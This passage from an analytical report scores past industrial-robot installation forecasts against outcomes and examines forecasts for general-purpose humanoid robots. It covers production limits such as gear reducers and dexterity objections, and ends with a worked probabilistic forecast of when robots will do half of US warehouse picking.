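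ARK had some reason to expect this. BCG's *How Robots Will Redefine Competitiveness*, by Zinser, Rose and Sirkin, reports that engineering costs for a spot-welding robot in the US car industry fell from $81,000 to about $46,000 in the decade to 2014.

The IFR's figures don't show whether the decline continued. Its three-to-one ratio of system sales to robot sales already appears in *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016) and, for 2018, in *Robot Investment Reaches Record 16.5 billion USD*. If the ratio is constant, integration has become cheaper at the same pace as robots, but the IFR appears to use three as a rule of thumb, so the ratio is weak evidence of a continued decline.

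ARK's forecast was too far off to count as an error of timing alone. If installations keep growing at the rate in the IFR's current outlook, a little under 8% a year, they will reach 3.4 million in about 2049, which is 24 years later than ARK forecast.

### Two other forecasts for 2025

BCG did much better. Working from 2014 data, Zinser and colleagues predicted that annual shipments would pass 500,000 by 2025, or 700,000 in a more aggressive scenario. Actual shipments fell between the two. They also expected the number of robots in use to pass 4 million, and it reached about 5.1 million.

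BCG expected the cost of an installed spot-welding system to fall from $133,000 in 2014 to about $103,000 in 2025. Hardware and software made up a quarter of the 2014 cost. At the same share, they would cost about $26,000 in 2025, close to the $24,000 that ARK attributes to BCG.

Some of BCG's other forecasts can't be scored because the installation statistics don't record the relevant quantities. Zinser and colleagues predicted that robots would do about a quarter of all manufacturing tasks by 2025, and that a versatile robot system in US electronics factories would cost less than $20 an hour by 2020. The share of tasks is a closer measure of displaced work than shipments are, so the part of the forecast that mattered most for jobs remains untested.

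Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm, expected annual robot shipments to grow by 22.1% a year in China and 20.4% a year in North America through 2025. Those rates, applied to 2015 sales, give about 505,000 robots for China and 233,000 for North America in 2025. Starting from 2016 instead changes these figures by at most a tenth. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, and the United States, Canada and Mexico together installed about 48,000. The forecast was therefore 1.4 times the outcome for China and almost five times the outcome for North America, where installations grew by less than 3% a year.

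### The IFR's own forecasts

The IFR publishes forecasts regularly and later counts the robots itself, so mismatched definitions are less of a problem. The first table covers its forecasts for the year of publication, which is one year beyond its latest data. It usually publishes them in September or October, when most of that year has passed.

The last column shows the error of a constant-growth rule that projects from the latest annual figure using the average growth of the ten years before it. All outcomes are the figures first published. The IFR later revised some of them by up to 5%.

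| Year | IFR forecast | Outcome | IFR error | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 290,000 | 294,000 | −1% | −7% |
| 2017 | 346,000 | 381,000 | −9% | −15% |
| 2019 | 421,000 | 373,000 | +13% | +29% |
| 2021 | 435,000 | 517,000 | −16% | −17% |
| 2022 | 570,000 | 553,000 | +3% | +5% |
| 2023 | 590,000 | 541,000 | +9% | +16% |
| 2024 | 541,000 | 542,000 | 0% | +12% |
| 2025 | 575,000 | 600,000 | −4% | −1% |

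The IFR's forecasts were too high or too low by an average of 7%, and the rule's by 13%. The IFR's largest errors came when the market changed direction. Its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) predicted a flat year, but its *Record 2.7 Million Robots Work In Factories Around The Globe* (2020) reported a fall of 12%. IFR (2021) then predicted growth of 13%, but the IFR's *World Robotics 2022* (2022) reported 31%.

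The IFR also failed to predict a smaller reversal in 2023. It forecast 7% growth in installations that year, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *World Robotics Report shows growth in all regions and major markets* (2023), but Forkliftaction's *Factory robot installations continue to climb* reports that they fell by 2%. The Forkliftaction article also gives the IFR's forecast for 2024, which was almost exactly right. Inzonex reports the IFR's forecast of 575,000 installations for 2025, which was slightly too low.

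The next table covers forecasts for three years after publication. The earliest comes from Robohub's *IFR predicts 15% industrial robot growth through 2018* (2015).

| Published | Year forecast | IFR forecast | Outcome | IFR error | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2018 | 400,000 | 422,000 | −5% | −27% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 414,000 | 373,000 | +11% | −8% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 521,000 | 384,000 | +36% | +13% |
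| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | 517,000 | +22% | +19% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | +6% | +29% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 500,000 | 542,000 | −8% | +12% |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | 600,000 | +15% | +36% |

The average error is 15% for the IFR and 21% for the rule. The IFR's advantage depends partly on the choice of rule, though a rule that extended five years of growth instead of ten would have had an average error of 33%.

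The error in the IFR's 2017 forecast depends heavily on which quantity is scored. *How robots conquer industry worldwide* (2017) overestimated installations in 2020 by 36%, but overestimated total installations from 2017 to 2020 by only 8% (about 1.7 million forecast, 1.56 million installed). It forecast a stock of 3.05 million robots at the end of 2020, within 2% of the 3 million that the IFR later reported. More than half of those robots were already in use when the IFR made the forecast, so an accurate stock forecast is weak evidence of an ability to predict installations.

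Some of the errors are partly due to timing. The IFR forecast 521,000 robot installations for 2020, and installations nearly reached that level in 2021. It forecast 630,000 for 2021, a level installations still hadn't reached in 2025.

### Whether forecasters expect too many robots

In most of these errors, the forecaster expected recent growth to continue. The IFR's forecasts from 2017 and 2018 followed several years of rapid growth and were much too high. Its 2021 forecast followed two weak years and was too low. ARK and Deepwater also expected fast growth to last for about a decade, which made their errors far larger.

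The IFR sometimes acknowledged this risk. In *Strong performance in the US, Europe and Japan*, Müller made the 2019 forecast of 12% annual growth from 2020 conditional on a more stable world economy. Despite the pandemic, installations in 2022 came within 6% of the forecast, so a forecast can turn out nearly right even when the reasoning behind it fails.

Five of the seven three-year forecasts were too high, and the average error was +11%. This is only weak evidence of a bias toward optimism, because a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time if each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low. The forecast periods also overlap, so the weak market of 2019 and 2020 made more than one forecast less accurate.

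Gaps in the record can also hide underestimates. In its September 2020 announcement, the IFR gave no figure for future installations and warned only that recovery to the pre-crisis level might take until 2022 or 2023. Installations passed that level in 2021. A numerical forecast from that autumn might well have been too low, which would have made the IFR's record look less optimistic.

The forecasts people remember can't show whether forecasters in general are biased, for the same reason that published case studies can't show how often robot projects succeed. ARK's forecast attracted attention because it was so far above everyone else's, so its failure is evidence against ARK's assumptions but not against forecasters in general. Scoring every forecast in a series, including the dull ones, is a better way to measure bias. The IFR's series comes closer to this, but it covers only one forecaster,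 which represents the robot industry.

### The outlook to 2029

The IFR now expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The constant-growth rule gives 654,000 and 846,000.

Past errors give a rough range for these forecasts. If the 2026 forecast misses by no more than the one-year forecasts in the first table did, installations will be between 580,000 and 780,000. The three-year errors give a range of 590,000 to 870,000 for 2029, and the bottom of that range would mean no growth from 2025. If future errors resemble past ones, each range has about a three in four chance of containing the outcome.

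Dividing the 2029 forecast by 1.11, to correct for the average overshoot, would lower it to about 730,000. Seven forecasts are weak evidence for such a large correction, but an earlier forecast for 2026 already looks too high. IFR's *Foreword WR Industrial Robots 2023* (2023) predicted 718,000 installations for 2026, about 10% more than the IFR expects now.

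## Forecasting when general-purpose robots take over manual work

Industrial robots have decades of sales records to extend. General-purpose robots have almost none, so a forecaster has to build the date from its parts. Robots must first become able to do the work at a cost employers will accept. Factories must then build enough of them, and workplaces must buy them, install them and reorganise around them. Building and installing can overlap, so roughly

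date = capability date + the longer of building time and absorption time.

Most published forecasts cover only one of these parts. Someone who expects capable robots in 2030 may agree with someone who expects robots to do most warehouse work by 2045, because the first forecast is about capability and the second is about adoption.

### How fast factories could build them

In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks, then ask how quickly manufacturers could build more of them. Humanoid production was about 16,000 in 2025 and has been doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection, because fast growth is easy from such a small base and few buyers want the robots for productive work. They put more weight on four-legged robots, which buyers already use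 for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of those in 2025, and output doubles every ten months.

To estimate the effect of a sudden surge in demand, they looked at how wars had changed the growth of production.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
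| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

The forecast treats wartime speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.2 times as the most comparable. It assumes that growth in humanoid output slows to a nine-month doubling time, or 2.5 times a year, and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when demand surges. Multiplying that growth rate by the wartime speed-ups gives growth of 3.5 to 5.5 times a year, which brings output to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

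This result depends heavily on the growth rate before the surge. If humanoid output were only doubling every year by then, the same speed-ups would give about 4 to 17 million.

Denain and Rivière also estimate what factories would need. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Judging by Agility Robotics' factory, a humanoid plant could make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, close to the figure for cars. Making 10 million robots a year would then take about 110 million square feet of factory, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, which is less than the car industry has managed.

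Gears are the tighter limit. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 precision gear reducers. The study assumes that six are planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hip, and four are cycloidal reducers, common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit output to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought the entire supply. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, would become scarce at about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

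Suppliers must make reducers to tolerances of micrometres but don't need clean rooms, so they can expand production. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 even without a surge, and think a surge could increase it 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids.

Allowing for both factories and gears, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. These are annual rates at the end of 2030, which are higher than the number made during the year because output is growing. If the rate tripled during 2030 to reach 2 million a year, factories would make only about 1.2 million robots that year.

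The study leaves out when robots will become capable of the work and how long workplaces will need to absorb them. It also leaves out robots that help build other robots, and assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. Its humanoid has fairly simple hands. Designs like Tesla's, with about 50 actuators per hand, could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would cut the number of robots from 1.5–3 million to 0.5–1 million. But a pair of arms on wheels needs fewer of the scarcest gears because it has no hips or knees.

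### The case for faster growth

Todd estimates that the world could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years, by converting its car factories. Todd points out that car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

Car factories already handle enough material to build a billion robots a year, but gears are a much bigger problem. At six planetary reducers per robot, that many robots would need 6 billion reducers a year, 2,000 times current output. To reach that in five years, suppliers would have to multiply their output by 4.6 every year. American synthetic rubber production grew about that fast in wartime, but it started from almost nothing and had government funding.

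A commenter on Todd's post raises a similar objection, arguing that whole regions of suppliers surround a large car plant and that a shortage of one part can stop the plant. The commenter also thinks robots need much finer assembly and more calibration than cars, and estimates 20 years for the move from laboratory to mass production.

Todd estimates that without converted car plants, it would take 17 years of doubling to go from making 10,000 robots a year to making a billion. Starting from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, yearly doubling would bring production to a billion a year in about 2041. At 30% growth a year, which Todd treats as a lower bound, reaching that level would take more than 40 years.

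Todd's assumed learning rate is a less serious weakness in the argument. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, a thousandfold increase would cut the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000. Roland Berger expects the parts of an advanced humanoid to cost $11,000 in 2035, when it projects output of 10 to 30 million a year. Todd's price could be about right even if the volume is far too high.

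*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, argues that growth will keep accelerating once robots can do all the physical work of making more robots. It estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar reach that figure in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper misprints these as billions), so it could in principle reproduce that capital in about two years. They think AI management would shorten this to a year or less. The second estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to about a year because new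 factories are expensive and slow to build.

The first calculation is optimistic because it counts only manufacturing's own capital. The mines, power stations and roads that supply factories would have to double too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower-growing kinds of capital could hold growth back. They doubt that raw materials will, because shortages have never capped economic growth. But economies in the past grew by a few percent a year, which left decades to open mines and find substitutes.

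The learning rate determines how fast growth accelerates. In the paper's model, halving the cost of a robot halves the time the robot population takes to double. The authors expect the cost to halve after one to five doublings of that population. The next table converts their range into learning rates and shows how long the population would take to grow a thousandfold.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate | First doubling takes one year | First doubling takes two years |
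|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 years | 8.7 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 years | 11.6 years |
| Cost never falls | 0% | 10 years | 20 years |

The 50% rate comes from ARK, whose forecast for 2025 was almost six times too high. North American prices for industrial arms suggest a rate of about 13%. Even at 13%, growth would be very fast once it began.

However, this process can't begin until robots can do nearly all the work involved, including making gears. A robot that can only pick parcels would not start it, so the process is a poor reason to expect warehouse robots sooner.

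Davidson and Hadshar's first stage could start earlier, because it needs only AI that directs human workers. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. Firms seem unlikely to achieve the threefold gain quickly, since the best ones often have better equipment and products as well as better managers. But even a small part of the tenfold increase would help companies build robot factories and refit warehouses.

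### Whether robots will be dexterous enough

All of these production estimates assume a capable robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks predicts that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The argument is that robots lack suitable training data for touch. AI systems learned speech, images and language from huge collections of examples, but engineers had first put those examples into a form that kept the important information. Speech systems, for instance, split up sound using methods that telephone engineers developed for human listeners. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Companies such as Figure AI and Tesla train their robots largely on videos of people working, which don't record how hard anyone is pressing.

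People rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which someone took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it, but four times as long with numbed fingertips.

Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. The robots mostly learn to turn what their sensors detect at each moment into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

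The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the person still lit the match and had learned to do so with working fingertips. One commenter on the essay argues that a machine could learn the same task from other signals. Brooks replies that they might well help, and that he is criticizing training with ordinary cameras alone.

Within months, robots with ordinary cameras did much better than this argument would suggest. Brooks had cited the 15 household challenges mentioned earlier as examples of the dexterity that humanoids lack. Benjie Holson, his colleague at the robot company Robust.AI, created the challenges and expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within three months, without force sensors. The system gets an idea of the forces from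 wrist cameras, which show how the fingers and objects bend. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also tested how much prior training on other robot tasks helped. A model trained on images and text but not on other robot tasks failed every challenge, while the company's robot model, given the same extra training for the challenges, succeeded about half the time. This supports the idea that robots can build up general physical skills, much as language models built up general knowledge. However, the tests used simple grippers, and one gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

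Holson considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining bottleneck. The robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and each step towards handling such variety seems to need ten times as much data. Holson adds that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024.

It is still unclear whether better software would be enough for robots to take over manual work. The participants in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* discuss whether today's robot bodies are good enough or whether their hands lack the necessary dexterity and touch. The answer affects how quickly robots take over as well as when. If only software is missing, an update could make robots that companies already own useful overnight, but companies will have to replace the hands if they are inadequate.

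Brooks also objects that walking robots are dangerous to people nearby. They stay upright by putting a lot of energy into their legs, and a robot twice as tall needs at least eight times as much. That energy can injure someone when the robot falls, so Brooks advises people to stay three metres away. A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics replies that factories already keep many robots apart from people, and describes a 24-month plan for a humanoid that could safely leave its enclosure. Wheels would also avoid most of the problem. Brooks expects that wheeled robots will be common within 15 years and that people will still call them humanoids.

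These objections are much stronger against a robot that replaces a nurse or a cook than against one that picks warehouse orders. Brooks's own essay describes how soft shipping packages and suction cups developed together, which made parcels easier for robots to grab. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks allows that the dexterity of working robots may improve markedly by 2036, but predicts that it will still be far below a person's. Robots could take over a lot of picking even if that prediction is right.

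### What current forecasts assume

Investment banks and consultancies mostly forecast sales. Lichtenberg (2026), in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, reports Bank of America's forecast that annual humanoid shipments will grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. The bank's earlier forecast for 2030, reported in OODA Loop's *World to host 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060*, was 1 million. The bank expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030. If shipments grow at a steady rate, cumulative output will double about seven times in that period, so the implied learning rate is only about 10% per doubling. The cost forecast is therefore quite cautious, and the sales forecast depends much more on whether the robots are useful than on how fast costs fall.

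Its forecast for 2060 is harder to defend. Even if robots last ten years, keeping 3 billion in use would take 300 million new ones a year. Roland Berger's optimistic scenario has 200 million new robots a year in 2050.

Low forecasts can be as wrong as high ones. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) predicted 1,000 humanoid shipments in 2025, but Denain and Rivière think manufacturers made about 16 times that many. The ABI report predicted 182,000 shipments in 2030.

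Forecasts of capability come mostly from individuals. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gives a median date of 2030 for robots that run households on their own, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Scientific American contrasts Brooks with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved.

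| Forecaster | Quantity | Date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research | 182,000 humanoids shipped | 2030 | A much slower start than actually happened |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million humanoids shipped | 2030 | Buyers find them useful before they match people |
| Roland Berger | 1 to 3 million humanoids made | 2030 | Software and suppliers catch up with the hardware |
| Roland Berger | 10 to 30 million humanoids made | 2035 | Advanced models cost $20,000–30,000 and $2 an hour to run |
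| Denain and Rivière | A rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year | End of 2030 | Very capable robots cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 3.47 million household humanoids sold in total | Before 2031 | Homes buy early and in large numbers |
| Metaculus forecasters | Robots build a small house alone | August 2032 | Reliable work through a long series of different tasks |
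| Levine | Robots run a household alone | 2030 | Robots learn from their own deployment |
| Holson | Home robots | 2032 at the earliest | Reliability and safety take years after a good demonstration |
| Brooks | First profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity | After 2035 | Robots need much better touch data |

Apart from ABI Research's, the forecasts of humanoid robot output in 2030 are fairly close, at 1 to 3 million a year. They don't support each other much, though, because Bank of America and Roland Berger predict how many robots will be made, while Denain and Rivière estimate how many could be made if demand surged.

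If shipments grow at a steady rate, Bank of America's figures imply a total of about 2.4 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030 for all purposes, but Metaculus forecasters expect more than that for homes alone. Only 23 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast, and such groups can be very uncertain. An earlier version of the question had a median of 4.7 million, with the middle half of the distribution running from 1.6 to 11.3 million.

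Another forecast looks too low. In mid-2025, forecasters gave Tesla a 10% chance of mass-producing humanoid robots before 2028. Metaculus defines mass production as making 1,000 of one model. A year later, Tesla was reportedly building several hundred robots a week. At that rate it would pass 1,000 within weeks, but the question also requires the robots to work autonomously.

The more recent Metaculus questions come from a series with Epoch AI. The forecasters give an 80% chance that an organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031, and expect Chinese companies to ship 67% of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. Between 11 and 31 people answered each of these questions.

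Levine, Holson, Huang and Brooks all work for companies with a stake in when robots take over manual work. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips for robots, and Brooks's sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. The four forecasters' dates show that informed people disagree, but they aren't a survey either, and we can't average them into a probability.

### A worked forecast for picking in US warehouses

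The example below is a forecast of when general-purpose robots will do half of the picking work in US warehouses. Its inputs are judgements, meant mainly to show how the parts of the forecast combine.

Epoch AI grades robots on reliability, speed, cost and how well they handle new objects and places. In this forecast, a robot counts as capable when a paying warehouse can use it to pick ordinary stock and the total cost, including the robot's attendants, is less than that of human workers. Each input has three possible values, with a 50% probability on the central value and 25% on each of the others.

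| Input | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date (start of year) | 2037 | 2031 | 2028 |
| World output in the third year after that date | 500,000 | 2 million | 7 million |
| Share of output that goes to US warehouse picking | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Coverage of picking time at a converted site | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Sites converted each year, weighted by picking hours | 3% | 7% | 15% |

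The capability dates are a little earlier than most dates for home robots because warehouses are easier for robots to work in than homes. The slow date allows for the possibility that Brooks is right.

The slow value for output is the limit set by today's reducer supply, and the other two values come from Denain and Rivière's "clearly achievable" and "plausible" ranges. Output starts at 200,000 robots in the first year and grows by 50% a year after the third year, slightly slower than in Roland Berger's scenarios for 2030 to 2035.

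Counterpoint Research found that 5% of humanoids went to warehousing and logistics in the first half of 2026, and Bank of America cites a Counterpoint projection of 33% by 2027. If a quarter of those warehousing and logistics robots went to picking in the United States, US picking would receive between about 1% and 8% of the world's humanoid output. The share could easily be at the low end, since Roland Berger counts about 15,000 humanoids made in China in 2025 and about 500 in North America. Roland Berger also reports that export controls double or triple the cost of some critical components.

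The coverage values are based on the earlier picking example. Easy items took about half of the pickers' time, and boxing half of the awkward items raised the robots' share of the work to about three-quarters.

The evidence is weakest for the conversion rate. Walmart plans to automate 42 distribution centres over at least eight years, which is no more than 13% a year, and that is one determined company with a single supplier. Industrial robots took more than 40 years to reach companies that employ nearly half of American manufacturing workers, or about 1% of workers a year. General-purpose robots should be easier to install than Walmart's systems or industrial robots, but many warehouses are small or have short leases.

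US warehouse employees worked 3.62 billion hours in 2024. If picking takes 35% of that time, it accounts for about 1.27 billion hours a year. If each robot does 2,520 human-equivalent hours of work a year, as at the earlier picking station, half of the picking would take about 250,000 robots. If 3% of all robots built go to warehouse picking, factories would have to build 8.4 million robots in total, which takes 4.6 years on the central output path.

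If robots cover 75% of picking at converted sites, two-thirds of the industry has to convert before robots do half of all picking. If 7% of the industry converts each year, that takes 9.5 years. Counting from 2031, the central forecast is therefore the middle of 2040.

Combining all the values, and treating the inputs as independent, gives this spread.

| By the end of | Probability that general-purpose robots do half of US warehouse picking |
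|---|---|
| 2035 | 15% |
| 2040 | 47% |
| 2045 | 65% |
| 2050 | 80% |

The median is 2042, and 80% of the distribution lies between 2035 and 2055. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Date with slow value | Date with fast value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 2046 | 2037 |
| World output | 2040 | 2040 |
| Share to US warehouse picking | 2040 | 2040 |
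| Coverage | 2045 | 2038 |
| Sites converted each year | 2053 | 2035 |

The conversion rate affects the date most, shifting it by about 18 years. Robot output makes no difference in the central case, because even the slow path supplies enough robots before two-thirds of the industry has converted. Output matters only if warehouses convert quickly. At a conversion rate of 15% a year, slow output would delay the date from 2035 to 2038. Across the whole economy, though, where hundreds of millions of people do manual work, robot production could be the limit for many years.

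The forecast date also depends on how the target is defined. In the central case, general-purpose robots would do a quarter of the picking in late 2035, almost five years before they did half. The forecast covers only these robots, but warehouses already use dedicated picking arms, so robots of all kinds together could reach half sooner.

The model also ignores the shortage of robots in the first two years. Including it would add about a year to the central date. The model keeps picking hours at their 2024 level, but doubling them would not change the central date, because robots would still be supplied faster than warehouses could convert. A more serious simplification is that the model treats its inputs as independent. A very capable robot would probably both cover more of the work and persuade more warehouses to convert, while a mediocre one would do neither. The true spread is therefore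 probably wider, with more chance of a very early or very late date.

Half of the picking takes about 630 million hours a year. With one attendant for every five robots, the attendants would work about 200 million hours, for a net reduction of 430 million. That equals roughly 220,000 full-time jobs, or 12% of current US warehouse employment. Actual displacement would also depend on how much business the lower costs brought in.

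### Observations that should change the forecast

Each of these would change a particular input:

- A warehouse operator publishes several months of results in which general-purpose robots pick unfamiliar items with a 99% success rate and few attendants. This would favour the 2028 capability date. A customer's large repeat order would be almost as good, because the customer knows what the robots really cost. If neither has happened by the end of 2028, the 2028 date drops out and the median moves from 2042 to about 2045.
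- Large operators report how much of their picking volume passes through newly converted sites each year. If the industry settled at 15% a year, the median would move to about 2037. At 3%, it would move to 2053.
- The share of humanoids going to warehousing and logistics in 2027 is close to 5% instead of the projected 33%. Falling prices would then not be enough to make the robots useful, which would point to a later capability date.
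- Converted sites report how many hours people still spend on picking. These figures would replace the assumed coverage.
- Waiting lists for robots grow and prices stop falling. Production would then be the limit, and the supply of reducers would deserve more attention than it gets here.
- Regulators approve mobile robots with arms for work close to people. Warehouses could then add them without fencing off part of the building, which would speed up conversion. Roland Berger expects new safety standards to take at least two to three years.
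- AI systems start to plan warehouse layouts and set up robots at many sites at once, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. A conversion rate of 15% a year would then be too low as a fast case.
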